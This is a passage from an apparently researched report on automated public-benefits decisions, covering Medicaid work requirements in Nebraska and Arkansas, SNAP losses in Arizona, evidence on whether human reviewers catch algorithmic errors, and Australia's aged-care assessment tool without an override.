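Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs that staff would review every denial several times before it went out. These reviews can catch a misfiled reply but cannot reveal that someone who never replied is caring for a parent. He also said he would treat the number of appeals as the best sign of whether the process was working. At the time there were none, because nobody had yet lost coverage. A low number later will be hard to interpret, since people who do not answer an official letter are unlikely to appeal.

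A hospital told Eli McCreary of Omaha that his Medicaid had ended and that it would cancel his appointments unless he paid. He had been diagnosed with kidney cancer in June, and also had diabetes and a chronic lung disease. A call-centre employee told him that he had not met his work requirement. He had been in a drug treatment programme until March, which may have exempted him even without the cancer. According to Nebraska Appleseed, the lapse delayed his care by more than two months, and his insurer resolved it only after he turned 65 and the rule no longer applied to him. His account does not show whether the data matching failed or a request went astray, but anyone reviewing his file carefully should have asked whether he counted as frail.

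Other people suffered without appearing in any count. According to Nebraska Appleseed, a state employee wrongly told a blind mother in Lincoln that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. The mother asked her doctor about removing her port, a device under the skin through which she received daily treatment, while she still had coverage. She was not in the expansion group, so the rule did not apply to her. Her category did not appear on the website or on any notice, and only the third employee she reached could look it up.

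People who never applied because they thought the rule excluded them are even harder to count. Enrolment totals would give some indication, but the federal figures for Nebraska's expansion adults come out about six months late.

### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018 under a federal programme that let states experiment with Medicaid. During Donald Trump's first term, CMS approved such plans in 13 states, but because of lawsuits and a change of president, only Arkansas and Georgia launched one. Georgia's is still running.

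Arkansas also used automation to approve many people without asking them for anything. Most of those who had to file their own paperwork lost coverage, according to Tradeoffs. Ben Sommers, a Harvard economist who studied the programme, told PBS in *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* that tens of thousands of people in Arkansas and New Hampshire lost coverage or were about to lose it. Research on these earlier programmes found that many people who lost coverage had not known about the rules or could not manage the forms, and that employment did not rise.

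Nebraska has done better so far. More than a quarter of the people it had to contact appear to have lost coverage, compared with most of them in Arkansas. The comparison is loose because Nebraska's figures cover only its first two groups of renewals and its rules are different. Still, in both states the software cleared a large majority of people, and the losses fell on those the state had to contact.

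### Six months of checking without cutting anyone off

On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered states a six-month delay in enforcing Medicaid work requirements. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that states taking the offer must still check whether people meet the requirements, but can temporarily stop refusing or ending coverage for anyone who is otherwise eligible. This suspension can last until 30 June 2027. Landi's *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (2026) reports that CMS intends states to use the time to test and improve their systems.

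This is a national soft launch. Arkansas had planned its own before CMS made the offer. Families USA's *Nebraska’s Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* reports that Arkansas intended to start its new programme in July 2026 without dropping anyone until federal law required it.

States have until 11 December to decide whether to use the extra time. Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, named Connecticut and California among the first to say they would. By 24 November about a dozen states had said so, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), an Associated Press report. Iowa, which set its start for 1 December, said it would not. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement, though the president could veto that.

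The six months will be useful only if states find out who would have lost coverage and why. If Ray does not answer, an employee can call him, learn about his mother and work out which question on the form confused him. A state that only counts unanswered letters will learn much less, and the count may be misleading, because people who know their coverage is safe for now have less reason to reply.

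Some states will need the time for more basic work. Anna Sever, an executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run their Medicaid systems, told the Associated Press that many states were ready but some still depended on decades-old computer systems.

### Half of Arizona's food aid recipients

The law that created the Medicaid condition also extended the existing work rules in SNAP, the food aid programme, to healthy people aged 55 to 64 and to adults caring for children aged 14 to 17. Nationally, the number of SNAP recipients fell 14 percent, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. Forecasters had expected a slower fall.

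The number of recipients in Arizona fell by about 50 percent, more than three times the national rate. State officials told the Associated Press that the state's struggles to put the new requirements in place had driven the drop. Agencies rarely give that explanation, and the comparison with other states supports it. Congress changed the rules for the whole country, so the new rules alone cannot explain why Arizona's drop was so much larger.

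The figures do not show how many of the people who left still qualified. The national decline may also include people who found work or no longer met the new rules. But Arizona shows the risk of relying on enrolment totals. A state that wanted a smaller programme could take a 50 percent fall as proof that the rule was working, whereas Arizona's own officials blame how it was administered.

### Ineligible, or defeated by the form?

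Supporters of the Medicaid requirement see it as a fair condition for adults who can work. CMS calls Medicaid for this group "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout" and cites evidence that people with jobs are healthier. It also acknowledges that healthier people are more likely to have jobs, so the link does not show that a work condition would improve health. Gonshorowski hopes to use the new information to refer people to job programmes. Supporters also expect the requirement to save about $325 billion over ten years.

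They have a reasonable point about people who do not reply. Someone with neither a job nor an exemption gains little by filling in a form that says so. If many of those who did not reply were in this position, the state recorded ineligible people as procedural denials, and the 92 percent figure greatly overstates the role of paperwork in the losses.

Georgetown's researchers say that red tape caused the vast majority of Nebraska's Medicaid coverage losses, and Phil Galewitz of KFF Health News reaches a similar conclusion in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (2026). They are right about how people lost coverage, but some of their language implies that nearly all of those people qualified, which the state's data do not establish. Procedural losses were also common before any state applied the new rule, according to the national renewal figures for April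 2026.

One way to test the two accounts is to compare Nebraska's results with the federal forecast. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), CMS assumed that 15 percent of enrollees would lose coverage, 9 percent because they did not meet the condition and 6 percent because of administrative barriers. In Nebraska the total so far is about 7 percent, with less than 1 percent for not meeting the condition and a little over 6 percent for not supplying information. The forecast for paperwork was nearly exact, but the forecast for people failing the condition looks much too high. Even if all 533 had failed it, the share would be only 7 percent.

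Nebraska's first two months are a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere, because Nebraska accepts many declarations and still counts any month in the past twelve, while other states have older software and many more people to check. Renewals will also take place every six months, so people could miss a letter at either of two checks each year. If 6 percent lost coverage over paperwork at every check, nearly 12 percent would lose it after two, though people who have managed the form once will probably manage it again. National forecasts therefore vary. CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that, while the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects between 4.9 million and 10.1 million in 2028 alone, according to The Washington Times (2026).

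Nebraska could find out fairly cheaply how many of its 490 procedural denials were wrong. Staff would telephone or visit 100 of those people, chosen at random, and work out whether each had met the condition or qualified for an exemption. If 50 of the 100 had been wrongly denied, the true share among all 490 would probably lie between about 41 and 59 percent. The people who are hard to find are the most likely to have moved away, so staff would have to report them separately. The private insurers that manage Medicaid coverage for the state could help, because they receive a list of the people who have left their plans and know where each of them lives and which doctors they were seeing.

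## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Many governments promise, as Nebraska did, that staff will check the software's denials before they go out. These checks help only if staff can recognise a wrong result and are willing to change it.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume a person can tell when the software is wrong, and says most research suggests otherwise.

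An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". Many laws with such a ban also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but this helps only people who know about that right and have the energy to use it, and by then the decision has already harmed them.

Giving the clerk real discretion does not solve the problem either, because of automation bias. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as Dana's caseworker would if she refused the application with the correct payslips open on her screen. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert. When officials do override the software, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green cites American judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. These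 judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Under policies that call for "meaningful" review, reviewers are usually expected to understand the system and weigh all the evidence. Green found little evidence that either requirement works. In several experiments, explanations made people trust the software more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

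Green also concludes from this that a reviewer who catches few mistakes can be worse than no reviewer. The reviewer's presence reassures legislators and the public, so the agency can keep using a system that nobody would accept on its own. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion. The reviewer also takes the blame for the system's mistakes. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green says that if an agency expects staff to override a system often, it should repair the system or stop using it.

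The EDPS has since reached a similar view, writing that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is now used to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does.

The argument about blame seems right regardless of the experimental results, because a caseworker who approves a bad result rarely had any say in buying the software. The claim that people cannot catch errors is less well supported for benefits decisions. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, and a caseworker can look up what Dana earned, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will abscond. Green also argues that reviewers have a nearly impossible task because agencies adopt algorithms that outperform people. That is true of some risk scores, but agencies buy rules engines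 mainly to process large numbers of cases, and a caseworker with this month's payslips has more current information than software using an old wage record.

Wilson and colleagues summarise a review of more than a hundred experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But when the person alone was better than the AI, the pair outperformed both.

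### Experiments with officials and professionals

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands trust a machine's advice more than a human's. Participants made a decision about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Automation bias would have led the first group to follow the advice more often, but that group did not do so in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

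The second experiment also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence: following advice when it matches a stereotype and doubting it when it does not. It occurred with both human and algorithmic advice.

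A third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. Again, they gave advice no more weight when it came from an algorithm, but this time they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently dominated Dutch news, had made officials unusually alert to discrimination, in which case this result may not last.

These results are less reassuring for benefit agencies than they look. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from a machine than from a person, but a reviewer who defers equally to software and colleagues will still pass on the software's mistakes. Participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, while a benefits clerk may have to search for it in a long scanned lease with dozens of other files waiting. The finding of selective adherence probably applies best to fraud checks and assessments of need,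 because judging whether someone is telling the truth leaves more room for prejudice than applying an income limit.

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI discriminated. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, and noted that a fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of people's own prejudices.

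The participants may have been careful and still missed the discrimination. It is hard to see in a single case, because any one rejected woman may have a weaker application than the man who was accepted, but it becomes visible in the totals. Similarly, if a benefits agency's software sends too many foreign-born claimants for investigation, the agency can't expect a caseworker handling one of those claims to notice, so someone has to compare the groups.

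It is unclear how much of this applies to experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on work that resembled their jobs. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. This is a reason to expect caseworkers to do better than online workers, though caseworkers judged by how many files they close also have an incentive to hurry.

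### When the scores were wrong in Pittsburgh

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches public records and produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. When the predicted risk of removal was very high, the tool marked the case for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

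The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, for example by reading a count as zero, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

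Staff paid attention to the tool, since their decisions moved closer to its scores after August 2016, but they did not follow it blindly. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose true score was higher than the one shown, and around 30 percent of the rest. They investigated the highest-risk cases at about the same rate even when the score shown was more than 12 points too low. The visits that followed supported their judgment. More than half of the investigated families with an understated score in the 11 to 15 range later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

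Staff were much worse at dismissing false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases the screen marked for investigation, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. The lower rate shows that they noticed some of the errors, but most of the wrongly marked families still got a visit. At lower scores, there was little sign that staff corrected overstated risks.

This matters a great deal for benefits, because wrongful fraud accusations and mistaken suspensions usually start with a false alarm. A child-welfare worker who ignores a high score risks a child's death, so workers naturally investigate when in doubt. A benefits official might similarly lean towards refusal if auditors punish overpayments and nobody counts wrongful denials.

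The finding is also limited because "wrong" here means only that the tool displayed a miscalculated score, and most of the errors were small. Because the study used past decisions, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did well. They think the most likely explanation is that staff heard the telephone call and could open the original records, where the miscounted facts were still correct. Staff also had time to look, and had done the job for years without a score. It is unknown whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

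### A reviewer who does not know the answer

Reviewers can have the facts of a case and still miss a mistake if they don't know the rules. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave deliberately difficult questions about food aid to caseworkers at charities in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered 49 percent correctly without help from a chatbot. Charity staff don't decide claims, but a reviewer who would get half the hard cases wrong alone is poorly placed to correct the software's mistakes on them.

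*Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people working with a language model were less accurate than the model alone. Participants choosing between two answers were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, which scored 75 percent by itself. They resisted the model somewhat more when it was wrong.

The way a system presents its result may also influence the reviewer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy changed their answers about 6 percent of the time whether the advice came from AI or a human analyst, but the adviser's stated confidence made a clear difference. Cadets are very different from benefits staff, but an agency that plans to display "98 percent match" beside a suspected duplicate claim should first test whether reviewers who see that figure ever disagree with it.

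### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person a fixed set of questions and entered the answers, and the software assigned a profile, which determined the kinds of help the person could receive. People given the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from work, were ineligible for much of what the job centre offered.

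Clerks could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The explanations included lack of time, fear of having to justify the change to a supervisor, and a belief that the computer was more objective. The government abandoned profiling in 2019, after the constitutional court found fault with its legal basis.

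The clerks had one of the advantages of the Pittsburgh staff, since the person was sitting in front of them and could explain a gap in the answers, but they apparently lacked the time and the security to act on what they heard. Nobody can say how many profiles were wrong, partly because nobody can look up a person's "distance from work". The figure also excludes any cases in which a clerk quietly changed an answer to get a different profile.

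The Australian officials who telephoned job seekers in the Penalty Zone were much more willing than Polish clerks to reject what the system flagged. The officials had to gather information the computer did not have, whereas the clerks had to contradict a result it had already produced.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters or made them repay sums they could not afford. Some families lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

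People often attribute the scandal to a discriminatory algorithm. From 2013 the authority did use a statistical model to score applications for the risk of a mistake, and it sent those with the highest scores to staff for a manual check. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International, which examined the model in 2021, reported that staff received no information about why the model had selected a family.

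Such a reviewer knows that something may be wrong but not what, so the natural response is to ask for every contract, invoice and bank statement and keep looking until something is missing. A long enough search will find a receipt missing from many honest people's paperwork. Pittsburgh's staff also saw a score without an explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might even have discouraged them from opening the records. But the staff had to decide whether a particular call described a child in danger, and they had the call itself, while the Dutch reviewers had only a suspicion about a file.

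The amount parents then had to repay depended on how officials read the law, not on the model. Officials read it as requiring parents to repay the whole year's allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and a mother could document only €800 of her €1,000 share. She had to repay all €9,000 under this reading, whereas a proportionate rule might have reclaimed around €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until 2019, so even the judges who reviewed these cases often confirmed the result.

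Officials made matters worse by labelling many parents' conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, which denied those parents an ordinary repayment plan. A separate team investigated childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped the allowance for whole groups of their clients. Those families came under suspicion because of the agency they had used, not because of the risk model.

The model therefore helps explain whom the authority checked, and why the burden fell unequally on people without Dutch nationality. The debts were so large because of the law as officials and courts applied it, and officials also refused to believe parents or let them pay gradually. A perfectly fair model would have spared some families a check, but it would not have helped a mother with €200 of missing receipts whose file an inspector picked at random. Better reviewers would not have helped her much either,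 because an inspector who applied the strict rule correctly would still have demanded €9,000.

Another Dutch system, a rules engine called Avola, helps one city decide welfare claims. Legal experts check the coded rules, and caseworkers make the final decision. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues asked eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society groups to map how the system could fail. Even with the legal checks and human decisions, the participants identified wrongful denials, and people's inability to contest them, as possible dangers. They were anticipating problems, so the study does not show how often either happens.

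### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need a source of facts other than the software's summary. Pittsburgh's staff could correct a count of zero because the original records were one click away. If Dana's caseworker sees only the $2,900 wage figure the engine used, she can repeat the calculation correctly and still reach the same wrong refusal. The caseworker needs the payslips, or permission to telephone Dana or her employer.

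It also helps to look at those facts before seeing the result. Green is sceptical of most remedies but considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision first. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) also recommend, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, that reviewers make an independent judgment before seeing the machine's. In Dana's case, the screen could show the engine's figure only after the caseworker had entered the monthly income from the payslips, which would make a mismatch obvious. The extra step takes time, so an agency might reserve it for proposed denials.

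A reviewer should know the specific reason for the result. A caseworker can quickly check "Refused because the wage record shows $2,900 for March", but "high risk" gives her no specific fact to check. The explanations in most of the experiments described how a prediction worked, which a layperson cannot easily check, so the results don't necessarily count against giving reviewers specific reasons.

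The reviewer should also have to give her own reason for her decision. Agencies often require a written justification only from staff who override the software, which makes agreeing easier. Darapaneni and colleagues would require reasons for agreeing as well. A short note naming the document that supports the refusal would be enough, because she would have to open the document to write the note truthfully.

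Whether reviewers catch mistakes depends on their workload. A reviewer with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, including the time it takes to open it. If a proper check with one telephone call takes 20 minutes, the same person can complete 24 a day. An agency that assigns 120 anyway has in practice decided that staff will accept most of the system's results, even if its policy requires careful review.

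Reviewers need authority over the decision that matters. Australia's aged-care tool removes that authority from assessors altogether, but an agency can also limit it less openly. For example, a caseworker may be able to correct an income figure but not to grant the benefit when the engine has left out a category of coverage. Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that officials could once soften a rule for one person, while a rule in code stays rigid until someone redesigns the system.

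Formal authority to override the software also matters little if using it is bad for a reviewer's career. Polish clerks could change a profile but worried about doing so. Performance targets can discourage overrides even without any threat, if an override takes 20 minutes and an approval takes one. A manager can remove most of the pressure by counting a well-documented override as finished work and by asking for a second opinion on a sample of all decisions, including those that agree with the software. Requiring a supervisor's signature only for overrides adds to the pressure. Pittsburgh's staff overrode the tool despite such a rule, but they might have dismissed more of its false alarms without the rule.

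Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turn out. A caseworker who confirms a wrongful denial rarely hears about it, because a different office handles appeals and most people do not appeal. Practice alone does not seem to be enough, since researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. An agency could send each overturned decision back to the person who approved it and mark the missing fact.

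### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Agencies often know how many results their staff override, and it is tempting to treat a low number as a sign of accurate software. Critics tend to treat the same number as a sign of rubber-stamping. It can be either. Suppose software proposes 10,000 refusals and reviewers overturn 60 of them, or 0.6 percent:

| Situation | Wrong refusals proposed | Overturned correctly | Overturned by mistake | Wrong refusals that go out |
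|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, alert reviewers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, passive reviewers | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 940 |
| Poor software, confused reviewers | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 990 |

In general, the override rate is

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong results that reviewers overturn, and *f* is the share of correct results that they overturn by mistake. An agency that knows only *r* cannot work out the other three. A high rate is equally hard to read, as the American judges showed when they overrode recommendations often and for the worse. Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats frequent disagreement as evidence of meaningful review, and a manager could satisfy it by telling staff to overturn one case in ten.

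### Measuring review with planted errors

The agency can measure *d* by giving reviewers some results that it already knows to be wrong. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A benefits agency could take closed cases in which the right answer is certain, change the names and dates, attach a wrong refusal, and mix them into the normal queue. It has to block the resulting letters so that no planted error reaches a real claimant. It should also mix in disguised cases with correct refusals to measure *f*, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every refusal would get a perfect score.

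If reviewers overturn 120 of 200 planted wrong refusals, their detection rate is 60 percent, though with that sample size the true rate probably lies between about 53 and 67 percent. If they also correctly overturn 90 real wrong refusals over the same period, there were probably about 150 in all (90 ÷ 0.6), of which they missed about 60. Allowing for the uncertainty in the detection rate, they missed roughly 45 to 80, an estimate that the override rate can't provide.

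The calculation is valid only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the agency should copy faults it has already seen. It should report the results separately for each kind of error. Reviewers might catch 80 percent of outdated wages but only 10 percent of cases in which the engine skipped a route for disabled workers, because nothing in those files looks odd. The agency would then need to find the second fault by testing the software rather than by hiring more reviewers.

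Planted errors should also be rare, because people who expect a mistake in every fifth file will search harder than they normally do. If one file in a hundred contains a planted error and 20 reviewers each handle 40 files a day, the agency needs 25 working days to plant 200. Staff should know that the tests take place, but not which files are used. Managers should use the results to improve the process. If managers use them to discipline individuals, reviewers will soon learn to protect themselves by overturning any doubtful decision.

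If reviewers catch few of the system's mistakes, the agency can test whether the software's answer is misleading them by giving the same 200 files to a second group of caseworkers without showing any result. If the second group decides 180 correctly and the first got only 120 right, seeing the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. This effect is called automation bias, and asking caseworkers to decide before they see the software's answer may reduce it. If the second group also gets only 120 right, the problem is in the training, the documents or the rule itself.

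The method can also detect selective adherence. A single file would not reveal this bias, so the agency plants many pairs of files, enough to rule out chance. The two copies in each pair go to different reviewers and differ only in the claimant's name or nationality. If reviewers correct wrong refusals more often for applicants with Dutch-sounding names than for those with Moroccan-sounding names, the agency has found a bias.

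Green wants agencies to run similar experiments before they adopt a system, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who will use it, and to keep monitoring afterwards. None of the 41 policies in the survey required a test of the reviewers before launch. An agency that uses a soft launch already has the queue, staff and proposed denials needed for such a test, so it can check whether its reviewers catch errors before any of the software's denials take effect.

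## What happens when assessors cannot override the result?

Australian aged-care assessors may see that a result is wrong and still have no power to change it. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor has visited or telephoned each older person who wants help at home and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then sets the funding level. The official who signs the decision must accept that level.

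### From answers to a funding level

Support at Home, Australia's national home-care programme, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing. It began with eight levels of ongoing funding, worth about A$11,000 a year at level 1, A$22,000 at level 3, A$30,000 at level 4 and A$78,000 at level 8. The difference of about A$8,000 a year between levels 3 and 4 buys about an hour and a half of help a week at A$100 an hour.

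The Australian National Audit Office describes the algorithm as rules-based. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain its three layers. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well existing help meets their needs, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make a case more complicated than others like it. Assessors can use up to 11 standard clinical tests to inform their answers. The programme's legal rules set out the first two layers, but not the equations in the third.

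The algorithm does not use assessors' notes when it sets a person's budget, officials told a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Joan, a hypothetical 84-year-old widow, can't shower alone, but her need is partly met because her daughter helps her every morning. If the daughter is about to start a job with early shifts and the form has no box for that, the assessor can type it in as a note. The assessor uses the note to write Joan's support plan only after the algorithm has fixed her budget.

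A separate algorithm decides how urgent Joan's case is, which affects how long she waits for the money.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played older people. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 real assessments in three months. The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

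Taylor Fry's opinion covered a system that would run alongside funding decisions without making them. The firm wrote that it would be prudent to run such a system for a time with no direct effect on funding. The firm did not examine the model itself, or whether the model would be good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance had promised assessors an override. The department explained the restriction in a new manual dated 31 October 2025, the day before the programme started.

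Assessors can still use the override button to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. If they try, the software prompts them for a reason, and the department monitors how often each organisation does this. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prevents the change by tying each level to fixed criteria. Restoring the override would therefore require a change in the law but little new software.

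At the Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the official who signs the decision was for. Julia Atkinson of the department answered that the official checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Legally there is a human in the loop, but that person vouches for the answers, not the result. The department could not say how often these officials had challenged the algorithm's result.

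### The case for a fixed result

The government's best argument is that, under the old system, two people with similar needs could receive very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 percent of approved packages were at the top level in 2024–25, but the share was as high as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. A family that argues well may also get more from a sympathetic assessor than a widow who says she is managing. A fixed formula gives both the same level if their answers are the same.

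Budgets matter too, because money that one person does not need could pay for someone who is waiting, whom the assessor never sees. Recipients of the old packages had accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which the department treats as a sign that awards were too generous. If assessors raised 20,000 people a year by one level, at A$8,000 each, it would cost A$160 million, enough to support more than 5,000 other people at level 4.

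These figures support the argument but do not prove it. One region may have frailer applicants, or may have assessed mainly people who had waited until they were very ill. Some recipients may have left money unspent because they could not find a care worker. To show that assessors were the cause, the department would need to have several of them assess the same people and compare the levels they chose.

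A formula is also only as consistent as the answers that go into it. About 24 percent of assessments take place by telephone, where the assessor can't watch someone get out of a chair. If one assessor records that Joan needs "some help" and another that she needs "full help", the algorithm will treat the same woman differently. An assessor who thinks the result is unfair may also be tempted to choose the answer that produces a higher level, which means using discretion without recording the reason.

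### What the objectors have seen

The clearest failures have involved people with motor neurone disease, which can progress from a weak hand to paralysis in months. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly missed the urgency of such cases. Clare Sullivan, who heads the charity MND Australia, said in its *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the inquiry had to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for the disease. This helps everyone with the diagnosis, but people with other fast-moving illnesses have to wait for officials to notice that they need one too.

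Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers earn more when clients receive more funding, so they have an interest in finding results that are too low. QOSHE's *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* (2026) reports that an expert who helped design the system has also objected to it. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and an effective review. They warned that a tool can produce unequal results even if it does not explicitly use age.

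The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed wrong results on the people entering the answers. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that this missed the point. An easy way to test the dispute would be for a second assessor to see the people with disputed results and fill in the form again. If the level changes, the first answers were probably at fault, but if the answers match and clinicians still consider the level unsafe, the formula is at fault.

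Requests for review have risen sharply. Liao counts 989 in the tool's first seven months, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about ten times as many a month. Publicity may explain part of the rise. The department had closed 606 of the requests by early June, and Liao gives the outcome of 541:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
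| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59 percent of the decisions they either upheld or altered. An earlier count was much more favourable to the tool, with 24 changes among 181 completed reviews, but that total may have included withdrawn requests. Neither figure is an error rate for all assessments. Australia carried out more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so at that pace fewer than 1 percent led to a review request, and nobody has checked the rest.

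Joan has 28 days to ask for a review in writing. The reviewer can correct an answer that the assessor got wrong, but presumably has to apply the same section 81-10. If every answer is right and the level is still too low, the reviewer may have nothing to correct.

### Parliament and the Ombudsman

In June 2026 Health Minister Mark Butler announced a three-month review of the tool. The review did not cover human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). On 2 July, despite the government's opposition, the Senate passed a bill to restore assessors' power to override the tool's result. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock sponsored the bill (Australian Greens, 2026, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*). According to HelloCare (2026), it would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and would let people assessed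 since November 2025 ask for a reassessment.

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Aged Care Minister Sam Rae promised a different form of oversight, which the government would design itself. The government has since added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding does not seem to fit the person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still decides the level. This would help Joan if the first assessor had misunderstood how much her daughter did, but not if the form had no place to record the relevant fact.

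On 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had earlier found the automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments unlawful, published his findings on the assessment system. He concluded that the department had administered it unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not explain how the tool turned answers into results, and without more openness it was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, one on explaining and publishing automated rules and the other on independent audits.

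He recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

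According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a Senate committee's interim report has since also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. The committee found that faulty scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and nursing homes too early.

### Two American formulas that courts opened

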